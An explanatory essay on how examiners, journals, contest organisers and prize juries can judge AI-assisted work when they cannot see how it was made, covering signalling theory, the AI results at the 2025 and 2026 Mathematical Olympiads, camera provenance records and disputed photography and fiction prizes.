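# Judging AI-assisted work when judges cannot see how it was made

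## What judges learn from seeing how work was made

Examiners, journal editors, employers and prize juries have rarely judged only the finished work. A teacher who read a good essay could usually assume that the student had written it. A hiring manager could assume that a careful cover letter had taken the applicant an evening, and an editor could treat clear writing as a weak but useful sign that the rest of the research was careful. These assumptions were sometimes wrong, but they were right often enough that judges relied on them, mostly without noticing.

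Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, reason and produce code, have weakened all of them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of the AI-written exam answers and gave those answers marks half a grade boundary above the real students'. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) describes research on the same problem, published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and the sector body Advance HE. The research drew on the views of 244 staff and 91 students, and concluded that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own.

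AI-assisted work is anything to which an AI system contributed, whether it polished the sentences or produced all the content. Process evidence is whatever shows a judge how someone made a piece of work, including what help they had and how much time and effort it took. Output-only judging means judging the finished piece without any process evidence.

### Five questions behind one verdict

A judge who reads a submission may want to know any of five things:

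1. Is the work good?
2. Is the maker able?
3. Did the maker keep the rules?
4. Was the method sound?
5. Who deserves the credit?

When people made nearly everything themselves, a good piece of work was decent evidence on most of these at once. AI pulls them apart.

Output-only judging works best for assessing quality. A judge can run a program against tests, examine a photograph closely or follow a proof line by line without knowing where the work came from. These checks require expertise and time, though, which many judges lack.

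Ability is harder to judge. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) considers a test that lets candidates use an AI assistant. Someone who copies the question to the assistant and submits its answer can earn the same mark as an expert user, in which case "the score measures the AI". Suppose the AI's own answer passes a given question with probability c, and a candidate has the skill to pass it without copying with probability F. Candidates without the skill fall back on copying, so the overall chance of a pass is F + (1 − F)c. If c is 0.5, someone with no skill passes half the time. For candidates whose ability matches the question's difficulty, the question then provides only a third of the information it would if copying never worked, so the examiner needs three such questions to learn as much as one would otherwise show. If c is close to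 1, nearly everyone passes and the examiner learns very little about candidates' ability.

Proof of authorship would not fully solve this problem. Peh and colleagues cite research from 2021, before ChatGPT, in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. Conversely, Shakiba (2026) argues in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* that even a reliable finding that AI contributed to a student's work does not show whether the student understood it, checked it or could defend it.

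A text alone cannot show whether its maker followed the rules. The same AI-assisted essay may be allowed in one contest and banned in another, and two people can submit identical paragraphs that they produced in very different ways.

A paper's text does not always show whether its method was sound. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) describes a trial with AI research agents, which carry out several steps of research without a person approving each one. Referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but the referees seem to have been responding to something other than the flaws.

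Credit depends on who did what, but a finished paper reads the same whether a person or an AI had the central idea. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes that documentation of AI-assisted philosophy should let an evaluator find where a person exercised judgment, follow how the work developed, and have reasonable grounds to think that the author understood and endorsed the result. A polished final draft usually lacks most of the evidence needed for this.

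### Why signs of effort carried information

Economists have a standard account of how a judge can learn about something hidden from something visible. Spence set it out for hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which was part of the work behind the 2001 prize in economics. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that prize, describes the idea as people taking observable and costly actions to make private information credible.

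In Spence's model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Suppose half the applicants will produce 1 unit of value and half will produce 2, and that education does not make either group more productive. In money and effort, y units of education cost the more productive group y/2 and the less productive group y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive applicant would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer is right to treat it as a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work the same way.

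A costly signal, then, reveals quality because weaker candidates find it harder to produce. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, gives the equivalent condition from evolutionary biology: a signal survives if it costs fakers more than it costs the honest. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice. Worse, the requirement could persist even though the employer could not use it to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. If the employer pays the average, 1.5, to the educated and 1 to the rest, everyone will get educated as long as education costs less than 0.5, because anyone who skipped it would lose more in pay than they saved.

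In this model, a signal can still work after AI lowers the cost of producing it. If AI halved both groups' costs, the employer could raise the requirement to somewhere between 2 and 4 units and sort applicants as well as before. The signal fails if AI closes the gap between the groups' costs, or if the employer has no higher bar to set. Both seem likely for polished prose, since weak writers have more to gain from the help and there is a limit to how good a one-page letter can be.

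Cetemen and Ozdenoren reach a similarly qualified result in a model where workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers can buy output but not sell it, the market can still sort them by ability. Because weaker workers buy output, stronger ones must show more, and unless AI is very cheap, the strongest work harder than they did before. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work. Signals can therefore survive AI, but partly by growing in volume, which gives judges more to read.

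### What a judge loses when everyone can be polished

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows the size of the loss. Half of a contest's 1,000 entrants are skilled. Before AI, 80% of skilled entrants and 20% of unskilled ones submit polished work. AI raises those rates to 95% and 85%.

| | Polished entries from skilled entrants | Polished entries from unskilled entrants | Chance that a polished entry comes from a skilled entrant |
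|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 100 | 400/500 = 0.80 |
| After AI | 475 | 425 | 475/900 ≈ 0.53 |

A judge who picked entrants at random would find a skilled one half the time, so polish is now nearly useless as a guide to skill. Lack of polish still counts against an entrant, since only 25 of the 100 unpolished entries come from skilled people, but it now lets the judge set aside only 100 entries instead of 500. Nobody in the example became less skilled, and the average entry looks better than before. The change helps readers who simply want polished work, but it hurts judges who were using polish to find skill.

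Scientific writing seems to have undergone a similar change, and possibly a worse one. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used word patterns in abstracts to estimate which of 2.1 million preprints, posted between January 2018 and June 2024, had LLM help. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without LLM help, but a lower chance among papers with it. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The data cannot show that LLMs caused the change, the detection method is imperfect, and the models of that period were much weaker than today's. Still, the papers that most needed scrutiny would have misled editors who kept treating elaborate prose as a good sign. In hiring, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert,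 2025) found that cover letters lost their value in much the same way.

Judges who keep rewarding polish may also change what people make. Bichler and Gopal model authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation, and compare a journal, whose reviewers endorse papers as significant, with a platform that only checks technical validity. The journal encourages more substantive work only if its reviewers' reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold. If competition for research resources stays the same, that threshold falls as presentation gets easier. A review process that did no harm when good prose was hard to produce can therefore start to reduce the effort authors put into substance, even though reviewers behave as they did before.

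### Ways to replace the lost information

Three main remedies provide evidence of how a work was made. A disclosure rule requires makers to state whether and how they used AI. The requirements in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) include naming the tool, the parts of the work it was used for and the kind of help it gave. A process log is a record kept during the work, such as keystrokes, drafts, prompts or an AI agent's actions. A provenance record, such as an original camera file or a signed editing history, accompanies a work and shows where it came from.

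Judges also have three alternatives that do not depend on the maker documenting anything. Detection means inferring from the finished work, usually with software, whether AI produced it. In a supervised test, the maker works while the judge or a proctor watches, which is why the accountancy body ACCA began moving its exams back into test centres in March 2026. Direct checking means testing the work itself, for instance by rerunning its code or by formal verification, in which software checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic.

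These methods are not interchangeable, because they help answer different questions. Direct checking can establish that a proof is correct without showing who found it. Detection mainly helps judges decide whether the work followed the rules, and it is weak evidence even of that. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) points out that detectors give the same label to an article that AI wrote from scratch and to one that a person wrote and AI then translated. A supervised test is good evidence of ability, though under conditions unlike those of most real work. Logs can help show ability, method and who deserves credit if they are genuine, but computing teachers at a workshop reported in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) asked how anyone would know that the record of the process was not itself AI-generated.

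Some judges combine records of how work was made with supervised exams. In Shakiba's postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney, 87 students could use AI on group assignments worth half the marks, provided they declared it in a journal stored alongside their code. A supervised written exam without AI was worth another 30% of the marks, and students had to score at least 30% on it to pass the course.

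### The case for judging only the result

Many researchers doubt that judges should want evidence of how work was made at all. In a mailing-list discussion about AI-written conference papers, Ostermann (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, called bans on AI a rearguard battle and saw no reason, from a purely scientific perspective, to care how an excellent paper was written. Ostermann wanted instead to keep out bad papers that waste reviewers' time.

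Peh and colleagues make the most careful case for this position. Their scoring rule gives identical work the same mark, whatever the record shows about how it was made, and they offer four reasons. First, people are responsible for the work they send, however they produced it. Second, the recipient sees only the work and needs to know whether it is right. Third, an employer gets the joint product of an employee and an AI assistant, so that product is the performance that matters. Fourth, a judge who marked work down because AI had drafted it would reward rewriting over judgment, and could not apply the penalty consistently because nobody can reliably detect authorship.

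There is some evidence that knowing how work was made can distort a judge's verdict. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers rated papers that were identical except for the statement about AI use. Every reviewer gave a lower rating when the statement attributed all the work to AI. The paper concludes that reviewers should assess the research itself, meaning its data, code and analysis, regardless of who or what carried it out. That principle is reasonable, but to follow it, reviewers need access to more than the finished text.

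There is a strong case for judging the quality of work by the result alone. A sound argument is sound whoever made it, as Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) grants. But the essay argues that readers with limited time and expertise need some evidence about what deserves their attention before they have checked it. This serious practical limit applies to most judges most of the time, though it matters less where checking takes little time or expertise. Some prizes also require understanding, so a correct result is only part of what their judges are looking for.

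The view holds for method only when the judge receives enough to test the method, such as the data and code behind a paper. To judge ability, Peh and colleagues themselves go beyond the finished work. After a candidate submits, they switch the AI off and ask short questions about what the candidate's own work says or does. They also read parts of the record to see, for example, whether the candidate gave private data to an unapproved tool. For rules, the view amounts to proposing fewer of them. An institution can decide that it no longer cares whether entrants used AI, but if it keeps its rule on AI use, it needs a way to find out who broke it.

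The view is weakest on credit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) replies that the claim "holds only partially", because academic institutions both evaluate outputs and allocate credit to the people who produced them, and these are different tasks. A hiring committee may correctly judge a paper to be excellent and still not know whether to hire its author.

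## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and other contests: scores without a certified method

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students whose organisers control almost everything about how contestants work. On each of two days, students have four and a half hours to solve three problems with pen and paper. They may not talk to each other or to their team leader. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof. Because invigilators watch the students work, a score is good evidence of a student's ability.

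In July 2025, after the olympiad on Australia's Sunshine Coast, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced that their AI systems had earned gold-medal scores outside the exam room. Each system solved the first five problems and missed the sixth, for 35 points, the threshold for gold. Scientific American reported that only 26 of the 630 students scored higher. A year earlier, DeepMind's specialised systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 systems were LLMs that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

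### What the graders could confirm

DeepMind and OpenAI had their answers graded in different ways. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's answers by the same criteria they use for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points. OpenAI arranged its grading without the IMO. According to company statements reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed unanimously on the scores.

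Some people at the olympiad objected even to the word "official". *IMO 2025* (sragavan99, 2025), a volunteer grader's account, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from grading through channels that all the olympiad's officials endorse. It also describes employees of an AI company approaching graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony and asking them to mark solutions on the spot. The complaint seems to fit that episode better than DeepMind's result, which the president publicly endorsed. Both companies published their proofs, and the research group Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the five solutions (*We didn't learn much from the IMO*, 2025).

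The larger problem was verifying how the systems had produced the proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people were involved and whether anyone could reproduce the results. DeepMind's announcement says at the end that the IMO confirmed the answers were complete and correct but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model. The best certificate that any company obtained in 2025 therefore showed that its answers were correct, but not that it had followed the students' rules.

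What outsiders know about the process comes from the companies:

| | Students | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| Outside help | Pen and paper only | A collection of high-quality solutions to maths problems, plus general hints on IMO problems | No tools or internet |
| Parallel work | Each student works alone | Explored several solutions at once; number not given | Not described |
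| Graders | IMO coordinators | IMO coordinators | Three former medallists |

Formal verification would not have filled these gaps. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. OpenAI declined, he said, because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs of five of the 2025 problems, but they do not show how many failed drafts came before them or who helped.

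### How the conditions change a score

The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, explained the difficulty by imagining a student team whose leader bends the rules. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, or let them use textbooks, algebra software and the internet. The six students might work on one problem together and share their dead ends, while the leader steers them away from unpromising ideas. Or all six might write solutions separately, and the leader might submit only the best. If no solution was satisfactory, the leader could withdraw the team and never mention that it had taken part.

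In every version the students still write the solutions. But Tao argued that a team that might not always reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably reach gold in some of these versions. He declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method the company had not disclosed before the competition.

Both companies reported keeping to the students' limit of four and a half hours, but a company can run many computers at once and may fit months of work into that time. Tao likens this to a time machine in which the students live through months while the invigilator waits an afternoon. A fair comparison would need to limit computing as well as hours.

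DeepMind says it gave its model general advice on how to approach olympiad problems. Such advice is harmless and resembles what any coach tells a student, but a specific hint can give away most of a problem. A contributor to the discussion in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that if the prompt for problem 4 had contained the number 6 anywhere, that alone would be cheating. A judge could not detect such a hint from the finished proof and would need to see the prompts too.

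Tools matter because algebra software removes much of the labour from some problems, and a proof checker identifies wrong drafts before a grader sees them. Reproducibility matters because a single good run may be lucky. A system that earns 35 points every time is much more useful than one that does so once in twenty runs, but their best answer sheets could be identical.

### Picking the best of many attempts

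The number of attempts probably has the largest effect. Suppose a system has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If it makes n independent attempts and can always recognise a correct proof, its probability of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Take a hypothetical system that solves each of five problems 30% of the time and never solves the sixth:

| Attempts per problem | Chance of solving each of the five | Average score out of 42 | Chance of reaching 35 points |
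|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.5 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 76% | 26.6 | 25% |
| 32 | More than 99.9% | 35.0 | More than 99.9% |

Drafting multiple proofs and choosing which to submit raises the same system's chance of gold from one in 400 to near certainty, without making it any better at writing a single proof. The graders see one answer per problem either way. A rule that allows only one submission does not prevent this, because the drafting and choosing happen before submission.

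The calculation generously assumes that the system can always tell its correct proofs from its wrong ones. Suppose instead that it approves 90% of its correct proofs and 10% of its wrong ones, then submits an approved draft at random. Of every 100 drafts, it approves 27 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, so about 79% of approved drafts are correct. More attempts cannot raise the success rate above that. With 32 attempts, the average score falls to 27.8 and the chance of reaching 35 points to about 32%. Attempts are also not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may misunderstand it every time. Knowing which drafts to trust is a mathematical skill, and OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that the company's model "knew" it lacked a correct solution to problem 6.

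Evidence suggests that this kind of selection mattered in 2025. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models, gave several of them the olympiad problems. According to Epoch AI, each model wrote 32 solutions, judged them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and submitted the winner. MathArena repeated this four times for each problem, so each model wrote 128 drafts per problem. The testers said informally that the tournaments had raised performance significantly.

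Even then, the result depended on the reporting method. Riehl wrote that none of the five models she listed, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a single completely correct solution. Epoch AI, taking the best of the four tries, credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving problem 3. It also mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who reported gold-medal performance from the same model with no extra training, only a more elaborate procedure around it. The professor had not registered that procedure in advance, so it does not meet Tao's standard, but the reported result supports the same conclusion as the calculation.

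### Does it matter, if the proofs are right?

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they change little. Nearly all high school students would still score zero even with extra time, teammates and a leader to choose among their answers. AI systems can also run many processes at once in ordinary use, so there is no obvious reason to forbid it. On this view, the testing conditions mainly affect comparisons between AI models of similar strength.

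That is a good reply to anyone who doubted that an AI system could write these proofs at all. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI or DeepMind had the better system, or how much such a proof cost to produce. Both questions were open in July 2025, and they could not be settled from the two systems' scores of 35 points each. The reply also does not support the comparison that most headlines made, between a system running under undisclosed conditions and a teenager writing by hand.

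The mix of problems also limited what the score could show, and even complete process logs would not have removed that limit. Epoch AI used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs in practice from about 5 to 50. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 25 or lower, and the one they missed was rated 50. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised system had already solved a problem rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the 2025 golds showed greater reliability on easy and medium problems but were little evidence of new abilities.

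### The 2026 olympiad: full marks, more conditions

The 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai, had more explicit conditions for AI entrants. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to return their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, said the test strictly prohibited human intervention and that it submitted its answers to the IMO organisers for grading.

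RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42 out of 42. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported this as a first for AI, and Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. The problems seem to have been harder for students than in 2025. The gold threshold was 29 points, six lower than that year, according to 中华网's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金 创新解法惊艳全场* (2026), a Chinese news report.

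These conditions address some of the items on Tao's list. A deadline stops a company from working on a problem for days, and a ban on intervention rules out the team leader who steers the students. But the companies received the problems and sent back answers, so the evidence that they obeyed the ban was largely their own word. A time limit also doesn't cap the amount of computing. 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026) credits Xiaohongshu's result to the system's mechanism for correcting its own errors. Correcting errors is a legitimate way to do mathematics, and people do it too, but an outsider cannot tell from a score of 42 how many rounds of correction it took.

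By then the score was becoming less useful for comparing AI systems anyway. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. When every strong system gets full marks, the remaining differences are in cost, speed and how much help each one needed. The olympiad was not designed to measure these aspects of the process in machines.

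### Contests that control more of the process

A contest can avoid relying on entrants' accounts by running the entries itself. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize does this on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants build on openly available models and submit their code, which Kaggle runs on problems the entrants have not seen. Nobody can give the system hints during the run, and every team has the same time and hardware limits. Winners must publish their methods.

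Under those limits, each attempt uses up part of a team's fixed budget. NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, an account by a winning team's employer, describes compressing the model to make it 1.5 times as fast and using a second technique for a further 1.8-fold speed-up. Together these make the system about 2.7 times as fast, allowing more or longer attempts in the same session. Teams can still make many attempts and select the best, but they all have the same budget for doing so.

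Sealed problems also guard against another kind of selection, in which a team tests many versions of a system on public problems and keeps the one that happened to do well on them. The NVIDIA team's final model did better on the unseen problems than on the public ones, which suggests that its earlier score did not come from such selection.

The main drawback of this approach is that it excludes companies that will not hand over their best models. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a student contest in building AI systems, tried a compromise when it opened a separate division for AI models at its August 2026 event in Astana. Under its published rules (IOAI, 2026), each company runs its own model and submits the solutions to Kaggle, which scores them all in the same environment. A model has six hours for three problems and may make at most 50 submissions per problem. People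 may start the run, watch it and restart failed services, but they may not correct or improve the answers.

Entrants must also declare what they used, including internet access, code execution, multiple agents and human-written prompts. The organisers expect them to publish the running time, the cost in dollars and the amount of text processed, partly to separate models that tie on quality. These disclosures cover most of what Dolinar could not validate in 2025. The cap of 50 does not limit how many drafts a model discards privately, but the cost figures should show whether a company used an enormous amount of computing to get its score, if the company reports them honestly.

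The division gives awards only to models that the public can access, so that its jury can rerun them to check that entries are honest. A company may enter one internal model, but that model gets a percentile ranking for reference and no medal. Neither of the systems that reached 35 points in July 2025 would have qualified for an award at the time, because neither company had released its system. This seems a sensible trade, because companies can still show how well a private model performs, and the organisers do not have to vouch for a process they cannot repeat.

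One remaining weakness is that companies with models in the contest may each nominate a jury member, although the olympiad's committee and board still make the binding decisions. Another is that rerunning a model later can show only that it did not need help, not that nobody helped it on the day. Under the rules, a ranking does not certify or endorse any model.

### When the contestant is a person with a hidden AI

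Entrants in online programming contests are supposed to be people, but they work at home, and the organisers see little more than the code they submit. Codeforces, which hosts many of these contests, adopted a rule in September 2024 that bars entrants from using AI to work out a solution but lets them use it to translate the problem statement or complete minor pieces of code. To enforce that distinction, moderators have to know where the main idea came from, which they can rarely tell from a short, correct program.

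Even if few entrants cheat, they can take most of the top places in a contest. Suppose 1,000 people enter, 20 of them can honestly solve every problem, and an AI system can too. If 5% of the other 980 secretly use it, 49 cheats join the 20 honest winners, and about 71% of the perfect scores are fraudulent even though about 95% of entrants followed the rules. Setting harder problems used to protect the top places, but it stops working once the AI system can solve them more reliably than the best entrants.

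A supervised on-site final is the most direct remedy. It works best when the online round only selects finalists, though entrants who hide their AI use can still take places from honest entrants who would have qualified. It is also expensive, and it removes the main attraction of an online contest, that anyone can enter from anywhere.

A separate AI division is easier to run but has a narrower use. In Astana, the organisers ranked the models apart from the students, which gave people who wanted to show off an AI system a legitimate place to do it. Such a division does not reduce the temptation to use AI secretly for a student who wants a student's medal.

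## Photography and fiction prizes: original files, drafts and signed records

Organisers who doubt an AI model's score can run the model again, but a prize jury cannot replay the moment a photograph was taken or watch a novelist write the same novel again. Juries have to work out how a piece was made from whatever evidence survives. A photographer usually has the camera's original file, which is hard to fake well. A writer has drafts, notes and a personal account, all of which a dishonest writer could produce afterwards.

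### Original camera files

In March 2023, the Sony World Photography Awards gave the creative prize in its open competition to *The Electrician*, a black-and-white portrait of two women by the German artist Boris Eldagsen. Eldagsen had made it with an AI image generator. He turned down the prize a month later, saying he had entered the image to test whether contests were ready for such work. The organisers replied that they had known of some AI involvement before announcing the result and had relied on Eldagsen's assurances. Juries can also mistake real photographs for AI images. In 2024, Miles Astray entered a photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another contest, the 1839 Awards, and won a prize before the organisers disqualified it.

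Several major contests therefore ask for the original file as well as the finished picture. A camera set to raw format saves its sensor's light readings almost unprocessed. The photographer then edits a copy, so a judge who has both files can see whether the edits changed only the brightness or also removed a lamp post. An AI-generated picture has no raw file, so a forger would have to construct one with sensor noise and lens distortion that match the supposed camera.

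World Press Photo, a leading contest for photojournalism, asks finalists for their original files. Those who shot in JPEG, a compressed format that is easier to fake, must also supply frames from just before and after the entry, so a forger would have to fake a consistent sequence. Wildlife Photographer of the Year, run by London's Natural History Museum, asks for raw files or untouched originals too. Both contests ban AI-generated pictures. Since its 2024 contest, World Press Photo has barred AI tools that enlarge or sharpen a picture by adding detail the camera did not record, though it allows noise reduction and automatic colour correction.

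A genuine file does not prove that the scene was authentic. In 2018, the museum disqualified Marcio Cabral's night photograph of an anteater at a termite mound after experts concluded that the animal was probably stuffed. Cabral denied it. He had supplied raw files from before and after the winning shot, but the anteater appeared in none of them.

### Disqualifications in 2026

In July 2026, the arts federation of Hohhot, in northern China, withdrew first prize from a picture of three sanitation workers laughing on a bench. Internet users had noticed garbled characters on two of the workers' vests, according to Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026). The federation said it had confirmed that the picture was AI-generated, but did not explain how it had confirmed this. *官方通报* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, describes how an employee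 of the local photographers' association, which ran the contest, looked at the picture after the complaints and told a reporter that it really was too fake. A careful look by the jury would probably have been enough in this case, but it will not be enough for long because newer image generators make fewer mistakes with lettering.

Nikon's Small World in Motion is a contest for films shot through a microscope. The winning video supposedly showed cilia, the tiny hairs that clear the airways, beating abnormally in a child with a rare genetic disease. Robert Hirst, a scientist at Leicester University who had diagnosed the disease for 20 years, wrote publicly that the cilia looked nothing like those of real patients and that AI had generated the video. Nikon at first defended the entry, saying that the winner, Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University, had used AI only to enhance real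 microscope data, which the rules allowed. In October, after re-examining the video and its supporting materials and consulting judges, Nikon disqualified it for breaking the rules on generative AI.

Khedkar (2026), in *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*, reports that Nikon would not describe its checks and said the decision was not a judgment of Xu's intent. Nikon found that the video broke the rules, but the public still does not know how much of it AI generated. This is partly because the word "enhance" is ambiguous, since a tool can sharpen blurry film by inventing detail. World Press Photo has a clearer rule that bans such tools.

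Sometimes a contest's rules don't make clear which changes are allowed. Bensimon (2026), in *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest*, reports that the picture won first place in a category that allowed "embellished" photographs. An original file would have shown the judges what the entrant changed, but they would still have had to decide whether "embellished" covered it. The fair later adopted new rules on generative AI.

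### How a signed provenance record works

Checking original files takes time, and viewers outside the contest never see them. A signed provenance record is stored in the picture file itself, so any software that supports the record can check it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Leica released the first camera that supports the standard in 2023, and Sony, Nikon and Canon have since added it to some models.

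The record depends on two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, however large the file. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different code. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a file has the same hash as yesterday, it hasn't changed.

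A forger could alter the picture and calculate a new hash. A digital signature prevents this. The camera holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits the hash, but not to make new signatures. A certificate from an organisation the checker trusts links the public key to the camera or its manufacturer.

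The process then runs as follows:

1. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash of the image.
2. It adds statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model, and hashes those too.
3. It signs the list of hashes with its private key and stores the statements, list and signature in the image file. C2PA calls this bundle a manifest.
4. If the photographer crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the camera's hash no longer matches the image. The software adds a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a link to the first manifest, and signs it with its own key.
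5. A contest's software checks the signatures and certificates, then hashes the picture it received and compares the result with the latest manifest.

If somebody paints out a lamp post in other software after the record is signed, the photo's hash no longer matches the one in the record and the check fails. The record does not normally contain the full original image, so a judge who wants to see what the crop removed must trust the editing software's list of edits or ask for the camera file.

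The record is easy to remove. Many websites discard it when someone uploads a picture, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. The picture looks the same afterward, and software can detect only that the record is missing. That is weak evidence of anything, because most genuine photographs have no record either. The standard lets makers add an invisible watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record, but this helps only if they added it in advance. A contest could require a record from every entrant, but this would exclude everyone with an older camera.

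An intact record shows that a device or program with a particular key signed this picture, and that any changes since then were added to the record. It does not show who pressed the shutter, or whether an anteater in the picture was alive or stuffed. Someone could also photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen and get a valid signature, so some Sony cameras record depth information that can reveal a flat subject. Flaws in the camera can also make its signatures unreliable. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer, Adam Horshack, used the multiple-exposure mode of a Z6III camera to get it to sign a picture it had not taken.

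For now, a photo contest probably gains most by asking for a signed raw file. The signature makes a forgery much harder to pass off, and the raw file lets judges see what the edits changed.

### Three disputed fiction prizes

A text has no equivalent of a raw file. If a writer copies out a chatbot's story, a signed record would show only that someone typed the words. The organisers of three major prizes still had to settle accusations of AI use in 2026. In each case, critics relied heavily on Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

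In May, critics alleged that AI had written "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Scroll.in quotes a Pangram researcher as saying that three of the year's five regional winners seemed partly or wholly AI-written, while no story from before 2025 did. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Nazir had also publicly praised LLMs. His praise made the suspicion more plausible, but it is hardly evidence of how the story was written.

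The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had relied on the writers' word. Its director-general, Farook, wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that submitting unpublished fiction to a detector would raise concerns about consent and ownership, and that the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed. The Foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. In June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Nazir later won the overall prize.

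One of the other accused winners, John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, told WhosWho.mt (2026) that documents showing how a story developed should carry far more weight than a detector's score. This is a good argument, but the Foundation gave no details of the documents' contents, so outsiders had little evidence to weigh against the scores. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the regional winners since 2012, ended the arrangement. The Foundation has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January while it reviews its rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

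The Caine Prize for African Writing published more of its evidence. In October, Vauhini Vara reported in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the winning story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza. Kundizeza denied using AI. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that he also rejected the idea that a change in style from his earlier work was suspicious, saying that writers improve and try new things.

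The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the drafts' metadata, the information that software stores about a file. The statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page lists four Word documents, up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025, and considerable correspondence with the poet who inspired the story. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story, and the award stood.

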